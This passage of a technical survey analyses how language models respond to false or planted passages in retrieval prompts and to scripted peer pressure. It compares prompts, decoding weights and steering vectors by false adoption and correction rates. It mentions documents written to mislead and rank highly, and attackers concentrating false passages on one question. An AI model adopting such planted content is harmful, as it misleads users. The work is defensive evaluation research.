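Setting L to 0 gives accuracy again, and setting it to 1 gives the score that Pham Van and Tran use. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability that the answer is right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% at L = 1 and 83% at L = 5.

For the copying and ignoring models, the effect of L depends on what the ignoring model does with the 20% of questions it can't answer. If it answers them all wrong, the two models break even at q = 20% for any L, because neither model abstains. If it abstains on them, copying is better only when q is below 0.2/(1 + L), which is 10% at L = 1 and about 3% at L = 5.

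Pham Van and Tran's results on ClashEval show that a test's mix of true and false passages can decide which method scores higher. They used 10,942 records, 89% of which had an altered document. With Llama-3.1-8B, a method called GenRead, which has the model write its own background text instead of reading the document, scored −9.5 points, while their own system scored −29.1. GenRead did well by ignoring the document and abstaining on 62% of the questions, but it was 53.9 points behind with unaltered documents. These figures imply that it led by about 29 points with altered documents, so the two would tie at a q of about 65%. GenRead would therefore score lower than their system wherever most passages are true.

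Pham Van and Tran prove a more general result. If only the mix, q, changes, the score of any method that does not use q is a straight line in q. The best achievable score is a convex curve that never falls below any of these lines. A method that does not use q may therefore match the best score at one mix and fall well short of it at another.

Their own system therefore has a setting, π, for the expected share of correct contexts. It was trained with π at 25%. When π is set to another value, the system multiplies the odds of every answer that comes from the context by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Moving π from 25% to 75% multiplies an answer's odds by nine, which raises a 40% probability to 86%, and the system gives that answer instead of abstaining.

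When the researchers set π to the actual share of correct contexts, the system beat the best existing method by 21 to 26 points with Qwen on mixes with a tenth to half of the contexts correct. The lead disappeared as nearly all contexts became correct, because following the context is then the best policy. The result depends on knowing the actual share, which a developer usually has to estimate.

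### A prompt that asks the model to verify

Developers often try to protect a model by telling it to check the passage first. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this on 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the same news style. One supported the right answer, one supported a planted answer, and one was insufficient (it contained no answer).

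Of the questions, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the tested models' training data ended, and 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after it ended. Five models answered both sets, and a sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered only the newer questions.

The baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they disagreed. The "Verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer based primarily on the passage or abstain. The false adoption rates in the table cover all items, not only known ones.

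| Model | False adoption, baseline | False adoption, Verify | Right with true passage, baseline | Right with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older events** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
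| **Newer events** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

On older events, the Verify prompt made all five models adopt more planted answers and give fewer right answers with true passages, so it is worse on both measures at every q. With o4-mini, 976 replies switched to the planted answer and 6 switched away from it. One question was whom Joe Biden had picked to lead the US health department. Given a false passage naming Julian Castro, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the baseline prompt but answered Castro under Verify.

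With true passages, most of the lost correct answers became abstentions. Under the baseline prompt, o4-mini answered 877 questions correctly whether it was given the true passage or the false one. On 195 of these, Verify made it adopt the false passage's answer and abstain when given the true passage. General caution can't explain this, since a cautious model would abstain in both cases.

On newer events, false adoption rose only for o4-mini. It fell for Claude 3.7, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and barely changed for the other two. Of the 247 replies in which Claude stopped adopting the planted answer, 243 became abstentions and 4 became correct. Claude also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly with a true passage.

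Whether that is a good trade depends on q and L. If the prompt turns w points of wrong answers into abstentions with false passages, and c points of right answers into abstentions with true ones, it is worthwhile when q is above

q* = c/(c + L·w)

For Claude, c is 15.6 and w is 10.7.

| Verify prompt, newer events | Right answers lost (c) | Planted answers avoided (w) | Break-even, L = 1 | Break-even, L = 5 |
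|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.6 | 10.7 | 59% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 12.0 | 62% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 81% | 47% |

These values are based on the assumption that every change is a switch to abstention, which is nearly true for the three models. Even if a wrong answer is five times as bad as a right answer is good, the prompt helps Claude only when nearly a quarter or more of the passages are false.

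Insufficient passages are a third kind in the mix, with their own weight in the formula. On newer events, under the baseline prompt, Claude abstained on 80.9% of these passages and GPT-4.1-mini on only 27.0%. GPT-4.1-mini could answer just 4.8% of the questions from memory, so most of the replies it did give must have been guesses.

Gemini 3 Flash both generated the passages and graded the replies. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample of 200 replies, but no people checked the labels.

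### Separating the check from the priority

The Verify prompt tells the model both to check the passage and to treat it as the main source. To separate the effects of these two instructions, Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on 902 of the newer questions. "Passage-first" told the model to prefer the passage over its own knowledge, with no instruction to check it. "Soft" told the model to weigh the two and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seemed wrong. The table gives the share of replies that adopted the planted answer.

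| Prompt | o4-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Passage-first | 97.3% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Verify | 95.6% | 79.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| Soft | 69.0% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 94.5% |

The Passage-first prompt, which gives the passage priority, raised false adoption in all five models. Under Verify, false adoption was 1.8 to 17.5 points lower than under Passage-first. For Llama 4, this drop was larger than the rise, so false adoption ended below the baseline. For o4-mini, the drop was much smaller than the rise. A model that adopts a planted answer under Passage-first is following its instructions. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of either instruction.

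The Soft prompt looks best for o4-mini, but Lai and Huang didn't run it with true passages, so its break-even can't be calculated. The model might also reject many true passages with this prompt.

### The mix of known and unknown questions

A second mix affects these results, because the passage matters differently for questions the model can answer from memory. If a is closed-book accuracy, overall accuracy is approximately

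A(q) = (1 − q)[a + (1 − a)H] + q·a·R

This assumes that false passages are equally common for known and unknown questions. They may not be, since an obscure subject probably has fewer reliable pages. With an a of 80% and a q of 10%, the model with Claude Opus's rates has an accuracy of 94% if all the false passages fall on known questions, because it resists many of them, and 89% if they all fall on unknown questions.

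The models in FutureBench differ greatly in how much they know. Of the 1,825 older questions with complete results, DeepSeek-V3 answered 749 correctly without a passage and GPT-5.1 answered 1,422. The next table gives the false adoption rate F on known items only. The Verify column is calculated from the reported changes, and the "Warning" prompt is discussed below.

| Model | Known items | F, baseline | F, Verify | F, Warning |
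|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 959 | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,091 | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| o4-mini | 1,139 | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |

On unknown items, the baseline rates were higher, from 53.8% for o4-mini to 94.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. A model that can answer fewer questions from memory therefore has a higher rate over all items, even if it resists false passages just as well on the questions it can answer. On newer events, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions from memory, so the rates there mostly measure how the models respond when they can't recall the right answer.

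For DeepSeek-V3, this change in the mix accounts for most of the difference between older and newer events. Applying its rates from the older events to the newer mix predicts a false adoption rate of 91%, and the measured rate was 93.4%. For GPT-5.1, the same calculation predicts 74%, but the measured rate was 92.0%. Perhaps GPT-5.1 retains partial information about many of the older events that it failed to recall when asked once, and this helps it reject false passages about them.

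Models are also hard to compare because the set of known items differs between them. F for DeepSeek-V3 comes from 749 questions, presumably about the best-known events, while F for GPT-5.1 comes from almost twice as many. H for GPT-5.1 would come from only the 403 questions it couldn't answer, which are probably among the hardest.

Testers can deal with this in three ways:

- **Use a common subset.** The tester calculates F only on questions that every model knows, and H only on those that none of them knows. All the models then face the same questions, as in the test by Luo and colleagues. But the subset can be small. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1 must share between 346 and 749 known items, and may share no unknown ones at all. It also changes whenever someone adds a model, and leaves out the questions on which the models differ most.
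- **Reweight the results.** The tester gives every model the same shares of known and unknown items. Over all older items, DeepSeek-V3's false adoption rate is 37 points higher than GPT-5.1's. If GPT-5.1 had DeepSeek-V3's mix, its rate would be 59% and the gap only 21 points, so over two fifths of the original gap comes from GPT-5.1 knowing more. Reweighting keeps all the data, but each model's known items are still different questions.
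- **Report all four cases.** The tester publishes the results for known and unknown items with true and false passages, and the number of items in each. Readers can then apply their own weights.

Reporting all four cases is the most useful because it lets readers reweight the results later, and neither reweighting nor a common subset replaces it. A common subset is a good way to check whether a difference between models remains when the questions are identical. When weighting the cases, someone choosing a product should keep each model's own mix, since users benefit from a model that knows more, while someone studying how models judge passages should hold the mix constant.

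### Does the warning prompt really cost nothing?

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned the model that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told it to trust its own knowledge if the two conflicted. On older events, this prompt lowered false adoption in all five models and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. It also restored most of the right answers that the models had lost to false passages under Verify, including 546 of 552 for GPT-5.1.

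A model that improved at one ability without getting worse at the other would do better than the baseline at every q. But a model that became more suspicious of passages would still get known items right, because it doesn't need a passage to answer them. Any loss of accuracy should appear on unknown items with true passages, and the average over all items could hide it. Lai and Huang report false adoption separately for known and unknown items, but they don't separate accuracy with true passages in the same way.

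The group sizes still limit how much larger the loss on unknown items can be than the overall loss. If accuracy on known items stayed the same, an overall loss of one point would mean a loss on unknown items of 1.7 points for DeepSeek-V3, 2.7 for o4-mini and 4.5 for GPT-5.1. The loss on unknown items could be larger only if accuracy on known items rose.

The newer events provide a better test because nearly all the items are unknown. The researchers tested the warning prompt on these events only with o4-mini, whose accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. This is close to the limit of 2.7, so the prompt probably does reduce accuracy slightly, though this doesn't show in the results for the older events. False adoption fell from 82.3% to 75.2%. If the lost answers all became abstentions, the prompt is worthwhile when q is above 26% at L = 1, or 7% at L = 5. It is far better than Verify,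 which lowered o4-mini's accuracy by the same amount and raised its false adoption.

The warning lowered DeepSeek-V3's adoption of false passages on unknown items from 91.6% to 68.6%, apparently without making it reject many true ones. This is puzzling because a model with no knowledge of an event shouldn't be able to tell two equally fluent passages apart. Either DeepSeek-V3 has partial knowledge of some of these events, or gains on known items are offsetting a larger drop in its adoption of true passages on unknown ones.

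### False passages within one prompt

So far, each prompt has contained one passage, and q has been the share of prompts in which it is false. A search system usually supplies several passages at once, which may be a mix of true and false. The share of false passages within a prompt has a different effect from q, because the model can compare the passages.

Suppose a system puts five passages in each prompt and 20% of all its passages are false. Every prompt might contain one false passage, or one prompt in five might contain only false passages. A model that gives the answer most passages support would answer every question correctly in the first case and get a fifth of them wrong in the second.

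*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied the mix of true and false passages within a prompt. It tested two models on 100 TruthfulQA questions, with three passages per question. The table shows how often the models gave a wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly without passages. It counts any wrong answer, not only those planted in the passages.

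| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The high rates in the first row are the main problem with this experiment. The supposedly clean passages came from an automatic search of Wikipedia, and nobody checked that they contained the answer. Changing all three passages from clean to false raised GPT-4o's rate by only 19 points, or 14 of its 74 known questions. Llama's slight improvement between two and three false passages is a difference of one question.

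Amirshahi and colleagues found a much stronger effect with ten passages per prompt. With one helpful passage, GPT-4.1 answered 97.4% of the general health questions correctly when the user's wording leaned towards the right answer. With one passage written to argue for the wrong answer, accuracy was 1.7%. If each passage counted equally, accuracy would be 78% with eight helpful passages and two of these false ones, and 21% with two helpful and eight false. The measured accuracies were 100% and 4%.

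The model therefore seems to follow the majority, although the majority also came first in the prompt, so its position may have contributed. The 4% also represents only one right answer, from what appear to be 23 questions. Still, the straight-line formula clearly doesn't apply to shares within a prompt. For a system that supplies n passages at a time, the tester should measure accuracy separately for each number k of false passages, then weight by how often each number occurs:

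A = Σ P(k)·Acc(k), for k from 0 to n

### How often real passages are false

A developer needs an estimate of q to use any of these formulas, but good measurements are scarce. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators read the search results for 458 queries, about nine per query, most of them from Google's top ten. They found that misinformation caused conflicts in only 5 queries (1.1%). In one of these, a page gave the date of a television season's last episode as the season's release date. Outdated information caused conflicts in another 62 queries (13.5%).

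These figures are shares of queries with at least one bad result, so the share of false passages must be lower. But annotators labelled misinformation only where the results disagreed, and would have missed an error that every page repeated. The researchers also chose queries, many of them about facts that change, from datasets known to produce conflicts, and they caution that the distribution may not reflect ordinary searches. For questions like these, out-of-date pages seem to cause wrong answers much more often than invented claims do.

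The source of the passages makes a large difference. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 16,331 Reddit documents for claims by US presidential candidates. They labelled 11.1% as misleading, 16.4% as supporting and the rest as unrelated, so 40% of the relevant documents were misleading. When a search returned one document, that document was misleading for 21.3% of the claims, and when it returned five, at least one was misleading for 44.8%.

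If misleading documents were spread evenly at a rate of 21.3%, about 70% of the claims would have at least one among their five results. The lower figure suggests that misleading documents cluster around certain claims or tend to rank first. Either way, multiplying an average rate by the number of passages would give the wrong P(k).

A document counts as "misleading" here if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict when relying on it. The 11.1% figure therefore isn't the share of false passages, because it could include a true post about another year and would exclude a false post that didn't lead GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. On this collection, all eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested were more accurate without documents than with retrieved ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, for example, fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with one document and 68.6% with five.

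Some studies measure disagreement instead. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the AI-written overview with the web page extract that Google displayed on the same results page. On 322 queries about baby care and pregnancy, 32.3% of the pairs were inconsistent. If one answer in each of these pairs were wrong, the average error rate would be at least 16%. But most of the inconsistent pairs differed in numbers or conditions, where both answers may be defensible, and only 1.8% of all pairs gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

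The share of false documents in a collection can also differ from their share among the documents that reach the model. In another experiment, Amirshahi and colleagues mixed helpful and harmful documents with ones that a language model had written to mislead. For the general health questions, these misleading documents made up about 77% of the collection but about 94% of the top ten search results, because they were designed to rank highly. An attacker who targets one question can push q close to 100% for that question while barely changing the average.

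Developers can estimate q for their own system by checking a random sample of the passages it retrieves for real questions. If they check 200 and find 6 false ones, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. That is precise enough to rule out the Verify prompt for Claude 3.7, whose break-even was 23% even at L = 5. It is not precise enough to choose between copying every passage and using a model with Claude Opus's rates, because the break-even for that choice is 4%, which falls inside the interval.

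## Drawing and reading the trade-off curve

In ClashEval, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer on 60.8% of known items and Claude Opus on 31.3%. A developer could probably bring GPT-4o down to 31.3% by telling it to trust passages less, but it would then accept fewer corrections too. The trade-off curve shows how many fewer corrections it would accept.

### How to draw the curve

The tester first needs a setting that changes how readily the model adopts what a passage claims.

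| Setting | What the tester changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | How reliable the prompt makes the passages sound | Text only |
| Confidence threshold | How sure the model must be of its closed-book answer for the system to keep it | A confidence score |
| Decoding weight | How much the passage counts in the choice of each word | Word probabilities |
| Steering strength | How far a fixed vector shifts the model's internal activations | The model's weights |

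Including a number in the prompt makes it easier to vary the wording in small steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this when testing whether a model can tell AI-written texts from human ones, using a sentence that says 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from AI. A tester could similarly state what share of the passages are false.

A confidence threshold takes the least compute to vary because it needs only two runs of the model. The tester saves each closed-book answer with its confidence score, saves the answer given with the passage, and then tries every threshold on the saved answers.

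The rest of the procedure is the same for any setting:

1. Keep the same known and unknown items throughout.
2. Set some of the questions aside. Use the others to find a useful range of values, and draw the curve only from the ones set aside. A tester who tries twenty values and reports the best one on the same items is partly reporting luck.
3. Measure the correction rate H and the false adoption rate F at each value.
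4. Plot F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis.
5. Add the points for ignoring every passage (F = H = 0) and copying every passage (F = H = 100%).

Some researchers plot the resistance rate R instead of F. The curve then falls from left to right, and abstaining on a known item counts against the model.

### Dominated points and coin flips

One operating point (the pair of rates at one setting) dominates another if it is better on one rate and at least as good on the other. If only these two rates matter, a dominated point is never the better choice, whatever the mix of true and false passages.

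A point can also be a poor choice without being dominated. Suppose setting A gives an F of 10% and an H of 50%, and setting B gives 40% and 80%. A system that chooses B with probability p, and A otherwise, has

F = 10% + 30%·p and H = 50% + 30%·p

As p goes from 0 to 1, this system moves along the straight line from A to B. A third setting with an F of 25% and an H of 60% is better than A on one rate and B on the other. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B gives the same F and an H of 65%, so the third setting is worse than the coin toss. The points worth using are on the outer edge, which consists of the best settings and the straight lines between them.

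A method that moves a model along its existing curve changes only how readily the model adopts passages. A method that improves the model's judgment moves it above the curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates these effects in another way, by scoring the evidence for each question and plotting the share of "yes" answers against the score. A change in readiness shifts the score at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", while better discrimination makes the line steeper. The paper studies when models decide to act, not how they treat passages, but a tester could apply the same analysis to ClashEval, whose false answers range from plausible to absurd.

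### The curve for a constant d′

If a setting changes only willingness, d′ stays the same, and d′ = z(H) − z(F) rearranges to

H = Φ(z(F) + d′)

Varying c in H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) gives the same curve. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form to model how people recognise items they have seen before.

For GPT-4o at Claude Opus's false adoption rate, z(0.313) is −0.49. Adding GPT-4o's d′ of 1.02 gives 0.53, and Φ(0.53) is about 0.70.

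| False adoption rate | Correction rate on GPT-4o's curve | Correction rate on Claude Opus's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 55% |
| 10% | 40% | 69% |
| 20% | 57% | 82% |
| 31.3% | 70% | 90% (measured) |
| 60.8% | 90% (measured) | 98% |

So a version of GPT-4o that followed passages less readily would accept about 70% of corrections, compared with 90% for Claude Opus. It would still do better than randomly deleting the passage from 49% of GPT-4o's prompts, which would give the same F of 31.3% but an H of only 46%.

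Each curve is a prediction from a single measured point and assumes equal variance, which means that z(H) plotted against z(F) has a slope of 1. If the slope were 0.6, GPT-4o's predicted correction rate would be 80%. The two models would share a curve only if the slope were almost zero, so Claude Opus very probably has the better curve.

Changing a model's settings can change its sensitivity as well as its criterion. Cacioli expected temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to change only the criterion. It changed both, because it also changes the answers whose correctness the model has to judge. A tester should therefore measure several points on the curve rather than use a formula to calculate them from one.

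The curve also shows which setting suits a given mix. Let a be closed-book accuracy and q the share of false passages. If the model never abstains, a small rise in H adds (1 − q)(1 − a) times that rise to accuracy, and a small rise in F subtracts q·a times that rise. Accuracy is highest where the slope of the curve equals

q·a / [(1 − q)(1 − a)]

On a constant-d′ curve, the slope is e^(d′c), so the best c is the natural logarithm of this ratio divided by d′. For a model with GPT-4o's d′ that answers 80% of questions from memory, the best c is −0.79 when 10% of the passages are false, which is also GPT-4o's measured value. When half are false, the best c is 1.35. Because its d′ is modest, the model should then mostly ignore the passages, accepting only 20% of corrections and 3% of planted answers.

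### Sweeping a decoding weight

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, calculate these probabilities once without the passage and once with it, then combine them using a weight τ:

p(token) ∝ p_without^(1 − τ) × p_with^τ

At τ = 0 the model ignores the passage, and at τ = 1 it reads the passage normally. Above 1, the formula penalizes tokens the model favors from memory. The well-known method context-aware decoding (CAD) uses τ = 2 in this experiment.

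Jiang and colleagues asked the model about each fact in three ways. They counted a fact as known if the model was right all three times and unknown if it was wrong all three times, then tested 400 of each. The table gives correction and resistance for three small models without chat training. The last row shows results for a method that adjusts τ at every token.

| Weight | Llama-3-8B, H / R | Mistral-7B, H / R | Qwen2.5-7B, H / R |
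|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 2% / 92% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 74% |
| τ = 0.75 | 71% / 18% | 66% / 16% | 73% / 4% |
| τ = 1 | 59.5% / 4.5% | 91.3% / 5.3% | 89.5% / 1.0% |
| τ = 2 (CAD) | 21.8% / 0.8% | 70.5% / 0.3% | 25.8% / 0.3% |
| Adaptive | 75.0% / 33.3% | 88.0% / 22.5% | 85.8% / 15.8% |

For all three models, τ = 1 dominates τ = 2. At τ = 2 the generated text starts to break down, so giving the passage more weight doesn't raise correction as expected. Qwen shortens "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", Llama keeps copying sentences after it has given the answer, and Mistral writes rows of underscores. Grading requires an exact match, so all of these outputs count as wrong.

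For Llama, τ = 0.75 also dominates ordinary decoding. For Mistral and Qwen, it is worse than choosing randomly between τ = 0 and τ = 1. Choosing randomly could match Mistral's 66% correction with about 24% resistance instead of 16%, and Qwen's 73% with about 14% instead of 4%. Developers using those two models would do better to delete the passage from some prompts at random than to set the weight to 0.75.

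The resistance figures are probably all too low. Even without a passage, the models scored only 72% to 92% on items they had just answered correctly three times, most likely because exact-match scoring rejects correct answers that contain extra words. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers were the planted ones, so readers can't calculate F.

The formula shows why a fixed weight can't do well on both rates. Suppose that from memory the model favors Paris over Lyon by 9 to 1 as the capital of France, and that after reading a false passage it favors Lyon by 4 to 1. The two answers are equally likely when

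τ = ln 9 / (ln 9 + ln 4) = 0.61

Below this weight the model answers Paris, and above it Lyon. If its memory had favored Paris by only 2 to 1, the answer would change at 0.33. Every item has such a switching point, which depends on how strongly the model's memory favors its answer and how strongly the passage shifts the model. Sweeping τ can separate true passages from false ones only if the model's memory is stronger when it is right than when it is wrong, or if false passages shift the model less than true ones do.

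The adaptive method compares the model's top probability with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more certain of its next token, the method sets τ between 1 and 2. Otherwise, it sets τ between 0 and 1. This puts all three models above the coin-flip line. At Mistral's correction rate of 88%, a coin flip between τ = 0 and τ = 1 would give about 8% resistance, while the adaptive method reached 22.5%.

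That is a real improvement on this test, but the models still lost at least two thirds of their right answers to false passages. Correction also fell by 3 to 4 points for Mistral and Qwen compared with ordinary decoding. On Natural Questions with correct passages, Qwen's accuracy dropped from 60.4% to 48.4%, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 31.6% to 36.4%. Because the method relies on certainty, it may lead an unsure model to adopt any passage that makes it confident. Unknown items with false passages would test this, but Jiang and colleagues left them out.

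Pham Van and Tran also tested decoding weights with both right and wrong contexts, using Llama-3.1-8B. One of their methods, AdaCAD, raises the weight above 1 in proportion to how far the context moves the model's predictions. With right contexts, AdaCAD scored 66.8 points (right minus wrong answers), the highest of any method, compared with 55.7 for a plain prompt. They tested wrong contexts on 267 questions that the model could answer from memory. The model answered 19.9% of these incorrectly with the plain prompt, 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. It answered only 11% to 13% correctly with each of the three, so most of the extra errors replaced abstentions.

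When the context was wrong, AdaCAD gave it an average extra weight of 0.375 if the model's memory was right and 0.367 if it wasn't. It therefore pushed the model toward the context about as hard in both cases, which moves the model along the curve toward copying. The plain prompt told the model it could reply that it had insufficient information, while CAD and AdaCAD used a different prompt, so the wording may account for some of the gap.

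### Steering between memory and passage

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) showed that a single vector can control whether a model uses its memory or a passage in the prompt. They gave models pairs of prompts, such as "What is the capital of France?" alone and the same question after the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon." In one layer of the model, they averaged the last-token activations for each kind of prompt, then subtracted the average with the passage from the average without it. They multiplied the resulting vector by a strength α and added it to the model's activations while it read new questions. Positive values of α favor memory, and negative values favor the passage.

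As α increased, the share of remembered answers rose smoothly and the share of answers from the passage fell. On NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions with altered passages, steering toward memory raised the share of remembered answers from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 46.5% to 54.6% for Qwen3-8B. Steering toward the passage raised the share of answers from the passage from 52.6% to 65.4% for Gemma and from 36.7% to 56.0% for Qwen. A vector from NQ-Swap also worked on other datasets, though on CounterFact it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of remembered answers by only 3 points.

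These curves show control over the model's choice of source but can't show better judgment. Every item in the sweep pairs a known item with a false passage, so the two lines are the resistance rate and the false adoption rate on the same questions, and one naturally falls as the other rises. Two vectors could produce identical curves while one lowered the correction rate from 90% to 85% and the other to 30%. Deleting the passage would also work better than any amount of steering toward memory, since the models answer all of these questions correctly without it. To draw a trade-off curve, Lou and colleagues would have to run the same values of α on unknown items with true passages.

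Steering also has drawbacks that are not visible in a plot of the two sources. Without a conflicting passage, steering toward memory lowered accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0% on four datasets. Strong steering also reduced the number of valid outputs, as the next table shows for Llama-3.1-8B. The counts in brackets are correct only if each percentage is a share of the valid outputs, which appears to be the case.

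| Dataset | Remembered answers, no steering | Remembered answers, selected α |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% of 1,711 (272) | 85.6% of 1,687 (1,444) |
| MacNoise | 46.7% of 1,047 (489) | 72.4% of 749 (542) |
| MemoTrap | 67.0% of 624 (418) | 85.6% of 465 (398) |
| CounterFact | 36.1% of 2,160 (780) | 48.1% of 1,565 (753) |

The effect on ParaConflict is large and real. On MemoTrap and CounterFact, the number of remembered answers fell slightly, but the percentage rose because the total shrank. A tester should use the same denominator at every point of a sweep and count broken outputs as failures.

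The grading also leaves out some of the best replies. At a medium strength, Llama said the first Ninja Turtles comic came out "in 1984, not 1999". This reply is correct and tells the user about the conflict, but it counts toward neither line because it contains both answers.

Lou and colleagues report that steering toward the passage also helps with more complex tasks. Llama gained most on RGB, where its score rose from 62% to 82%. RGB's passages are deliberately false and its answer key counts the planted answer as correct, so under the factual key this would be a rise in false adoption. On CRAG, which uses ordinary web pages, the four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points.

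### Six ways to resist peer pressure

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (August 2026) compared more prompts on both rates than any study of passages has, though they studied claims made by other models. They tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without options).

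Hussain and Nielbo first had each model answer alone, which sorted the questions into known and unknown items. They then told the model in the prompt that four other AI assistants agreed on an answer. That answer was wrong on known items, to measure resistance, and right on unknown items, to measure receptivity, the share of questions on which the model switched to the right answer. Receptivity is the correction rate with other assistants in place of a passage. The assistants' answers were scripted and, in the main tests, included no reasons.

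Without countermeasures, the models adopted their wrong peers' answer on 22.8% of known items in MMLU, 54.8% in GPQA and 71.0% in SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo tried six methods, four from earlier research and two of their own (the last two in the table). With five of them the model must answer immediately, and with the other it can reason first. The table gives the MMLU results and a break-even calculated from the changes in the two rates.

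| Method | What it changes | Resistance | Receptivity | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | – | 74.9% | 59.6% | – |
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% | 71% |
| Question Distillation | The model should focus on the question and ignore how the peers framed their answers | 80.0% | 53.8% | 53% |
| Empowered Persona | The model is a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% | 68% |
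| Reflection | The model should reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% | 66% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | The model should switch only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 69% |
| Reasoning-first | The model works through the question before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% | None |

Reflection raised resistance the most, by 7.9 points, but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. It therefore helps overall only if the peers are wrong in more than 66% of the disagreements where one side is right.

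The five immediate-answer methods and the baseline fall close to one straight line on each dataset. R² (1 is a perfect fit) is 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model facing a bare claim has only its own answer and its peers' answers to go on, so an instruction can make it favor one or the other but can't help it tell right peers from wrong ones. They wrote Anchored Reconsideration to improve both rates, but it fell on the same line.

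### How much the line proves

This explanation is plausible, but a line through six points can't prove that there is a limit. The R² measures how well the line fits the methods that Hussain and Nielbo tried, and it doesn't rule out a better prompt. Refitting the six MMLU points gives a slope of about −0.48, so each point of resistance gained comes with a loss of about two points of receptivity. This line can't hold everywhere, because extending it to zero receptivity gives an impossible 104% resistance.

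The methods on the line also differ from one another. On MMLU, Question Distillation has slightly more resistance than Empowered Persona and Anchored Reconsideration, and 4 to 5 points more receptivity. It is about 2 points above the fitted line. That may be noise, but a developer choosing among these prompts should still prefer it.

The methods also change more than the models' willingness to adopt a passage's answer. If we count every lost right answer as an adoption, the baseline's d′ on MMLU is about 0.91. At the same d′, Reflection's receptivity of 44.3% would correspond to a resistance of about 85%, but its measured resistance is 82.8%. Reflection therefore seems to make the models slightly worse at telling correct passages from false ones, although rates averaged over such different models give only a rough d′.

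Averaging over 23 models could create a trade-off that no single model has, so Hussain and Nielbo fitted a line to each model separately. The slope was negative for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two datasets, so averaging doesn't explain the trade-off. But each line also rests on six points, and a negative slope shows only that the tested methods with a higher value on one rate tended to have a lower value on the other.

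Lucky guesses complicate the GPQA result, because the models averaged only 36.9% accuracy on its four-option questions. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 34.4% of those answers on GPQA and 14.7% on MMLU.

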